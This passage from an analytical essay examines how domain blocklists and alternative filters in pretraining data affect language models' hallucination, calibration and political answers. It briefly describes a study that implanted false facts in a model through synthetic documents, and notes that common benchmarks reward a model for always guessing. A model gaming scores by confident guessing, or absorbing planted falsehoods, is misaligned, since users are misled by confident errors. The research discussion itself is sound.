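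The result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 percent of the facts in a sample appear only once, about 20 percent of the next facts will be new. A calibrated model therefore has to assign about 20 percent probability to facts it hasn't seen. It can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, since a person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

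Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With at least 99 percent probability, the error rate of a model in their setting is no lower than:

s − 2/E − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 0.20, N is a billion and the model is calibrated, it gets at least 19 percent of its answers wrong.

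An experiment supports the link between rare facts and errors. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 percent, false statements rose from about 0 to 50 percent of the models' output. Repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40 percent but made the models less well calibrated.

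The result applies poorly to facts that a developer removes selectively. Turing's method assumes that facts enter the sample independently, but a blocklist can remove every copy of a fact at once. Suppose five newspapers carry each fact and each paper has a 0.6 chance of removal. If the removals are independent, some facts lose four of their five copies, and the share of remaining statements whose fact appears only once rises from zero to 0.6^4, or about 13 percent. (With k copies and a removal chance of q, the share is q^(k−1).) This rise is a useful sign of how much the corpus has lost.

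If the five papers that carry each fact share an owner instead, 60 percent of the facts disappear and the rest keep all five copies. The method does not detect this loss, though it is far greater, because no remaining fact appears only once.

Blocking a site can even make the corpus look more complete. In a corpus of 1,000 statements, 200 might be facts seen once, half of them only on fenforum.example, the invented forum from earlier. Blocking the forum removes those 100 facts, which lowers the share of facts seen once from 20 percent to 11 percent (100 of 900).

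The theorem remains true, but it applies to questions that come up as often in use as they do in the filtered text. People in the forum's district will keep asking about their floods. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume training examples match users' questions, and they expect more errors when the assumption fails. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis, relates a calibrated model's error rate directly to the missing mass, the probability of facts absent from training. A blocklist increases this mass, but a developer can't estimate it by counting rare facts in the remaining text.

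The bound is also useless for yes-or-no questions, including many political ones. A question such as whether violent crime rose last year has only one wrong answer, so 2/E equals 2 and the bound falls below zero.

Losing facts doesn't necessarily harm calibration. A model with no information about someone's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives every date an equal chance. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models whose pretraining suppressed their recall of facts. These models were better calibrated than ordinary models at every size tested, and the gains were largest where the evidence was incomplete or misleading.

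But that method suppresses knowledge in general, while a blocklist can remove the evidence for one answer and leave the evidence for its rival. In the flood-warning dispute described earlier, a model trained on only the water authority's account would have seen nothing to lower its confidence in that account. On contested questions, confidence based on one-sided evidence seems a more serious danger than ignorance.

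### Confidence on disputed facts

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison involves an educational filter. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy and confidence of models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on nine data mixtures. Some mixtures used web text from RefinedWeb, and others used the educational pages in FineWeb-Edu. The paper measures confidence as the average probability a model gave to the answers it chose.

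FineWeb-Edu made the smaller model 5.0 percentage points more accurate on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but the correlation between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.68 to −0.12. In the larger model, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and the correlation rose by 0.16. A filter can evidently improve accuracy while making confidence less informative, and its effect on a small model may be a poor predictor of its effect on a larger one.

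These correlations are a crude measure of calibration, because a model that was 20 points too confident on every test would still have a perfect correlation. There were only four such tests, so one unusual score could change the correlation a lot.

Research on political claims has mostly measured accuracy. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could predict the verdicts of the fact-checking website PolitiFact on more than 6,000 claims. The models chose one of six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or replied that they didn't have enough information. Without web search or other help, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

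The scoring was strict, since confusing "Mostly true" with "Half true" counted as an error, and the newest models tested date from early 2025. Still, the low scores may help explain why removing news sites didn't lower a small model's scores on PolitiFact questions in the experiment described earlier. If the model could barely answer such questions to begin with, its scores had little room to fall.

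Studies that do measure confidence mostly use other subjects. They often report the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports an error of 23.5 percentage points for the confidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro stated on scientific claims. Combining the model's internal probabilities with the consistency of its reasoning reduced the error to 12.9 points.

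A model can be close to calibrated on average and still choose false answers when it should say "I don't know". In *PROOF* (2026), the open model Ministral 3 14B answered 52.4 percent of factual questions correctly, with an average confidence of 54.7 percent. But when every option except "I don't know" was false, it chose a false one 95.7 percent of the time. A blocklist could create a similar situation by leaving a model with only false accounts of an event.

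*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) studies confidence on one contested subject, climate change. It draws on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which state how confident experts are in each finding. The researchers warn that models may have been trained on the reports, and suggest experiments that remove such text from the training data to find out how much it matters.

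### What other people believe

Measuring opinion calibration requires comparing a model's answers with survey responses. Xu and colleagues recount that in 2023 Santurkar and others compared models' answers with those in the Pew Research Center's American surveys. The comparison used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that must move for the two distributions to match, multiplied by how far they must move along the answer scale. On a yes-or-no question, this is the difference in percentage points.

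One question in the Supreme Court survey that Xu and colleagues used shows how large such errors can be. It asked whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. The court had ruled that they couldn't, and 53.6 percent of respondents agreed, including 77.4 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats. The team collected 30 answers per case from each model. A model that gave the same answer all 30 times would be at least 46 points off the overall share who agreed.

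Only two of the eight models gave answers that correlated significantly with those of any group of respondents across the 32 cases. Correlation is an imperfect measure, since a model could exaggerate every majority and its answers would still correlate strongly with the public's. But the weak correlations suggest that these models' answers were a poor guide to American opinion.

People are often badly calibrated about their opponents too. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about environmentally friendly consumption and guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by 1.49 standard deviations, while Republicans misjudged Democrats' by 0.24. A chatbot set up to answer as a Republican predicted Republican views far more accurately than Democrats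 did.

Removing a group's own sites means that more of the remaining text about the group comes from outsiders. If a blocklist removed the sites where Republicans discuss the environment, a model trained on the remaining text might learn the Democrats' mistake. The chatbot's accuracy is encouraging, but the study covered one fairly mild subject and didn't vary the training data.

Researchers also need to specify whose beliefs they are asking a model to describe. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) tests whether models can reproduce partisans' misperceptions. One of its measures compares Democrats' estimates of Republicans' willingness to subvert democracy with Republicans' estimates of their own party's willingness. A model could match a Democrat's estimate exactly even when that estimate is wrong about Republicans.

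### The effects of post-training

Post-training can worsen calibration even if the pretraining data stays the same. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This is partly because pretraining minimizes the model's average error, so if raising or lowering its high probabilities would reduce that error, pretraining is not yet complete. Reinforcement learning optimizes for other goals, so it doesn't have the same tendency to correct miscalibration.

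Common tests also reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine marked answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A model tuned to do well on such tests should always guess. The researchers propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the penalty. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent confident.

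Political behaviour can change just as much. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B extra reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. They then tested it on matched requests, such as requests to praise or criticise socialism and capitalism. Its score for similar rhetoric on both sides rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its score for giving substantial help from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 and 76.3 percent on the same two measures.

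Even-handed treatment is different from opinion calibration. If 90 percent of the public holds a view, a model that presents opinion as evenly divided is off by 40 points, even if its tone is fair. But the experiment shows that a small amount of post-training can greatly change how a model discusses politics.

Some effects of pretraining data on confidence survive post-training. In *The Magic Correlations*, the data mixtures that made a model more confident after pretraining tended to make it more confident after post-training too. The average correlation was about 0.7 for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one. With only two sizes, we can't tell whether the correlation would keep weakening in much larger models.

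### An experiment that could measure the effect

Researchers could test this directly by training otherwise identical models on three versions of a corpus: the complete version, one without the excluded sites, and a control with the same amount of text removed on the same subjects, but from pages scattered across many sites. If the control model stayed calibrated and the model without the excluded sites did not, the cause would be the loss of whole sources rather than of text in general. The researchers would need several random seeds and at least two model sizes, because results can vary with both.

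The researchers would then collect disputed factual claims and count the documents on each side before and after exclusion. The formula predicts that each model's odds of A (its probability divided by B's) should change by a factor of r_A/r_B, which is 0.42 in the example above. If the odds change by about that much, the models' answers depend on the balance of documents. If they hardly change, something else in the remaining text, such as polls or related evidence, must be keeping them stable.

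The claims would have to include many that the excluded sites got right and many that they got wrong, or the choice of claims would decide the result. About 5,000 claims would reduce the standard error of a difference in accuracy between two models to 1 percentage point. For opinions, the team should ask each model to estimate survey results and to summarise debates, since a model might do one well and the other badly. They should run every test before and after giving the models the same post-training.

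### Can web search repair the gap?

In the PolitiFact study, web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. GPT-4o linked to the original PolitiFact fact-check itself in 46 percent of its answers, and GPT-4o mini did so in 44 percent. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page.

DeVerna and colleagues also gave models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which raised GPT-4o's score to as much as 0.90. Each summary included the verdict, so this mainly shows that a model can pick out the right summary and repeat its conclusion. Few contested questions come with such a verdict. The sources the GPT models cited were mostly reliable but leaned left, even when the researchers omitted PolitiFact.

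Search can't correct an imbalance if the same sites are missing from the search index. Suppose a model reads ten documents chosen at random from those about a dispute. If 30 percent of the documents assert A, the chance that none of the ten does is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. If exclusion has reduced A's share to 15 percent, the chance is about 20 percent.

Li and colleagues, who built the state media dataset described earlier, tested what happens when one side of a territorial dispute supplies the documents. They asked four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, in the languages of the countries claiming it. The models answered without documents, with Wikipedia articles, or with articles from state media. In some runs, a question in Russian, for example, brought up only articles from Russian outlets. In others, the articles came from the state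 media of every country with a claim.

State media moved answers towards the claims of the country that published it. The effect was strongest when the models read a country's English-language articles, which governments aim at foreigners. With those articles, the team's measure of geopolitical bias exceeded 100 percent for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. The measure compares how well answers agree with Wikipedia when the question is in the language of the country that controls the territory versus a rival's language, so it isn't the share of answers that changed.

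Reading Wikipedia raised the models' agreement with Wikipedia's account in seven of eight comparisons. Reading state media lowered that agreement in eight of sixteen comparisons, raised it in two and made no difference in six. All four models are now old, and newer ones may be better at recognising a government's point of view.

Every model's answers were more consistent across languages and less biased when it was given articles from all the rival countries instead of just one. This suggests that search works better when it returns sources that disagree, which becomes harder as independent outlets block crawlers and state-controlled ones allow them. But the answers also agreed least with Wikipedia when the articles were combined. The models had to name a single country, so an answer explaining who controls the territory and who disputes it could not earn credit.

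## Can unwanted content be removed without excluding whole sites?

A developer can remove much of the unwanted content on a site and keep the rest, usually for a small fraction of the cost of training. The methods differ in the errors they produce. Researchers have tested them mostly on medicine, weapons and hate speech, not on political viewpoints.

| Method | Harmless pages on a listed site | Main cost | Main error |
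|---|---|---|---|
| Checking large sites by hand | Return if the listing was a mistake | Weeks or months of reading | Small sites stay blocked |
| Classifying each page | Mostly return | Computing, often under 1% of training | Some groups lose more pages than others |
| Filtering individual words | Nearly all return, some with gaps | A specially trained classifier | Arguments lose some of their parts |
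| Labelling the source | All return | Almost nothing | The model may still learn false claims as true |
| Lowering the source's weight | Return but count for less | Almost nothing | The model may miss rare facts |

### Checking the largest sites

RefinedWeb's developers corrected their blocklist by hand, but only for the sites with the most matches. Checking more sites could recover much more text, because a few sites supply so much of the web's text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) counted the addresses in DCLM, a filtered version of RefinedWeb. The most common 0.2 percent, each with roughly 1,000 documents or more, covered 42 percent of the data, and the most common 2 percent covered 65 percent.

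If blocked sites vary in size to the same degree, the top 0.2 percent of RefinedWeb's 4.6 million entries would be about 9,200 sites. One person spending a minute on each would finish in four working weeks. Checking the top 2 percent would take about nine months, which would still cost far less than a training run costing millions of dollars. But about a third of the blocked text would remain unchecked, all of it on small sites.

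A manual check also helps only when a site was listed by mistake. Fenforum.example, the invented forum with 50 abusive pages out of 1,000, might be on the list for a good reason, and the reviewer would still have to keep all 1,000 pages or none.

### Classifying pages in stages

A staged pipeline uses a fast test to find suspicious pages and a better one to judge them. In *Deep Ignorance*, the first test was the term search described earlier, with terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the unwanted biology. The second was a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. In the text for the final stage of training, the search alone removed 9.36 percent of the documents, while the search and classifier together removed 4.96 percent, so the classifier kept nearly half of the flagged documents. The team used only the search on the much larger main corpus,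 so we can't tell from its trained models what the classifier would have done there.

A domain blocklist could serve as the first stage in the same way, with a classifier then applied to each page on the listed sites. RefinedWeb's uncorrected list matched 0.73 percent of pages, which would be about 1.8 billion pages if the same share held in the pool used for Olmo 3. Classifying them at the rate the Olmo 3 project paid for its quality classifiers would cost about $130, plus the cost of extracting their text. Even a classifier a hundred times as expensive would add only half a percent to the cost of training the larger Olmo 3 model. At the made-up error rates used earlier for a harm classifier, this second stage would restore 930 of fenforum.example's 950 harmless pages, along with 10 of its 50 abusive ones.

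The hard part is choosing a good classifier. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best in their initial test, scoring 0.96 on a measure that combines how much of the harmful text a classifier catches with how much of the text it flags is harmful. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Because Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, the team used the small model alone and also tried adding Sonnet as a second stage.

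Filtering with the small model lowered accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25, without a significant drop on harmless subjects. Adding Sonnet made the filter useless, since the trained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents in their initial test. They also suggest that written instructions may not capture what makes a text harmful. Both problems could be worse for a category such as political hate, which even careful readers disagree about.

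An older method uses a language model to estimate how likely a hateful sentence is to follow the opening of a page. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote several such sentences, called trigger phrases. For each phrase t and page d, they calculated ln p(t | d), the log of the probability the model assigns to the phrase after the page's opening. They removed a page if any phrase scored above −4, reasoning that the page probably expressed a similar view.

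The team applied this filter after a word list, and it removed 3.7 percent of the data. The resulting models predicted text better on two tests than models trained with the word list alone, but models trained on unfiltered data did best. The filter was also very imprecise. Human readers judged that 9.4 percent of the documents it flagged for removal were harmful, 83.2 percent were harmless, and 5.9 percent explained or opposed harmful views.

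Conditional-likelihood filtering is especially risky for contested questions because it selects text by viewpoint. A claim can fit naturally on a page that rebuts it, so the filter may remove the rebuttal too. Ngo and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to remove opposition speech from training data.

### Filtering words instead of pages

Token-level filtering removes unwanted words and keeps the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested it in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by trying to remove models' medical knowledge while keeping their knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for a useful test of dangerous knowledge.

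They labelled medical tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to flag medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu. In one version, the flagged tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced the flagged tokens.

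Filtering tokens removed medical knowledge more thoroughly than dropping whole documents, and it harmed the model's ability in biology less for the same loss of medical ability. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. One likely reason is that a model can learn a lot from short passages in otherwise unrelated documents. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages.

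On fenforum.example, this method could delete an insult from a discussion and keep the twenty replies about flooding. The first version might let a model learn how people answer an abusive claim without learning to write the claim. But a political view, unlike a medical term, is rarely contained in a few recognisable words. Deleting parts of an argument could leave a conclusion without its reasons. If the classifier mistook a dialect's vocabulary for abuse, it could remove those words from every site in the corpus.

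Models trained with placeholders easily learned to refuse medical questions while still answering others, but they struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. If the same holds for politics, a model trained without the debate about migration might recognise the subject but confuse the positions on it.

### Keeping a source and labelling it

A developer can also keep every page and put its web address in front of the text. Gao and colleagues call this metadata conditioning. During the first 90 percent of training, their models received a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document, but learned to predict only the document. The last 10 percent used no addresses, so the models would also work without them.

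A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Without the final phase, the average fell to 50.3. Replacing the addresses with random codes worked equally well, so the benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together. This fits the result from Allen-Zhu and Li described earlier, in which a marker on useful text greatly reduced the damage from junk. That model had no advance information about which text was useful and learned what the marker meant during training.

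Studies disagree about which types of label help. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that URLs sped up training but quality scores and topics did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality scores and topic information helped if they were detailed enough.

Labels can also make short questions harder to answer. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with half of the examples labelled with the grammar rules that produced them. Given the first five symbols of a sequence, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 percent of the time, while a model trained with the most detailed labels never did. Given 25 symbols, the two performed about equally well. This weakness could matter because people often ask political questions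 in a single line without naming a source.

### Learning a claim without learning that it is true

Suppose 300 of 1,000 documents about a dispute come from partisan sites, and 270 of those assert claim A. Only 30 of the other 700 documents assert it. Without source labels, a model that perfectly fits the text gives A a probability of 0.30. With labels, it can learn a probability of 0.90 for the partisan sites and about 0.04 for the others. The model still learns the claim and its supporters' reasons, but can associate them with the sites that publish them.

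This doesn't determine what the model answers when nobody names a source, because the average across all documents is still 0.30. The model also has to learn which sources to rely on, or the developer has to supply a trusted web address with the question. Gao and colleagues found that supplying an address can work to some extent. On a test of everyday knowledge, their model scored 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent when it began with 4chan's.

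Models can learn to rely more on text with some labels than on text with others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people invented aliases and trained a model on statements about which alias belonged to whom. Statements with one random tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, while statements with another tag contradicted them. They then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, but with no questions about them. Its later answers relied more on the new statements with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent, and it grew with model size.

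"Reliable" in this experiment meant agreeing with the rest of the training data. A model that learned the same pattern from web pages might discount a small site that was right when most others were wrong.

A plain warning is much less effective. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) continued training a 70-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents that presented a false fact as true. They repeated the experiment with a notice at the top of every document that labelled it false and, in one version, identified the false parts. The notices weakened the model's acceptance of absurd claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on plausible ones. When asked directly, the model could identify the documents as untrustworthy.

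Political falsehoods are often plausible, and the study's false facts included one about a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas. But the training was far more concentrated than ordinary pretraining, since a typical run used 40,000 documents to support a single false fact. The model also saw no other examples that could teach it what the notice meant, whereas Krasheninnikov's team gave its model many examples of each tag. A model may need such examples before a label affects what it accepts as true.

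No published experiment seems to show that source labels let a model learn a partisan site's claims without accepting them. The nearest evidence is from *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), which trained models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent, then tested them on questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. When the prompt gave the location, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with labels switched its answer appropriately in 24.1 percent of cases, compared with 21.4 percent for one trained without them. Labels didn't make up for missing text, since leaving out a continent's news made models worse at predicting that continent's articles with or without labels.

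Reliability ratings would be a more direct label than addresses, but they would put the rater's judgement into every document. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images and text judge news outlets, acknowledges that the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings it uses are contested. A single rating also can't show how a site's reliability varies by subject, a limitation that *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) highlights. With addresses, the model can learn these differences if the corpus contains enough evidence.

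### Changing how much each source counts

Another option is to keep a source but give it less weight, usually by sampling fewer of its pages. The weight has the same effect as a retention rate in the formula used earlier, so a weight of 0.4 shifts the balance of opinion as much as removing 60 percent of the source's pages.

With a weight of 0.1, a site with 1,000 pages would contribute about 100 pages. A model could still learn some of the users' dialect and arguments, but it would miss most facts that appear on only one page. Keeping every page but having the model read each one fewer times avoids losing those facts entirely, though the model can still learn rare facts much less well. In the junk experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, models that read each useful fact 100 times instead of 300 stored about 85 percent less useful knowledge.

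*POLITICS* (2022), an older example of weighting by political leaning, collected 3.7 million articles from 11 American news outlets, then discarded 37 percent so that left, centre and right contributed equally. This prevents a prolific outlet from dominating, but equal thirds won't match public opinion unless the public is divided the same way.

Adding text from under-represented communities discards nothing, and it is the only option here that can help when a community's writing was never in the corpus. The Swedish newspaper experiment shows that added text can teach a model a lot about a place, and Feng and colleagues showed that partisan text can change a model's political answers. Neither result shows that adding a minority's own writing makes a model describe that minority's views more accurately. The added text also has to be written by members of the community, not by imitators.

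### When a blocklist is still the better choice

The tests on African American Language showed that finer-grained filters aren't necessarily fairer to people. A carefully checked list of pornographic sites could remove less text written in a dialect than a classifier applied to every page in the corpus. This depends on the mistakes each tool makes, so a developer should measure what each one removes by dialect and by group before choosing.

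Developers have to exclude some material even if they lose useful pages with it. They shouldn't download pages from a site known to host child sexual abuse material in order to sort them, and a list of blocked addresses can prevent the download. Labelling dangerous instructions instead of removing them is a poor safeguard. Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained on labelled harmful text still learns what the text teaches, and a user may find a way to extract it.

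None of the finer methods can restore pages from a site whose owner has opted out. If the owner of fenforum.example has refused AI crawlers, the developer can get the 950 harmless pages back only by asking for permission.
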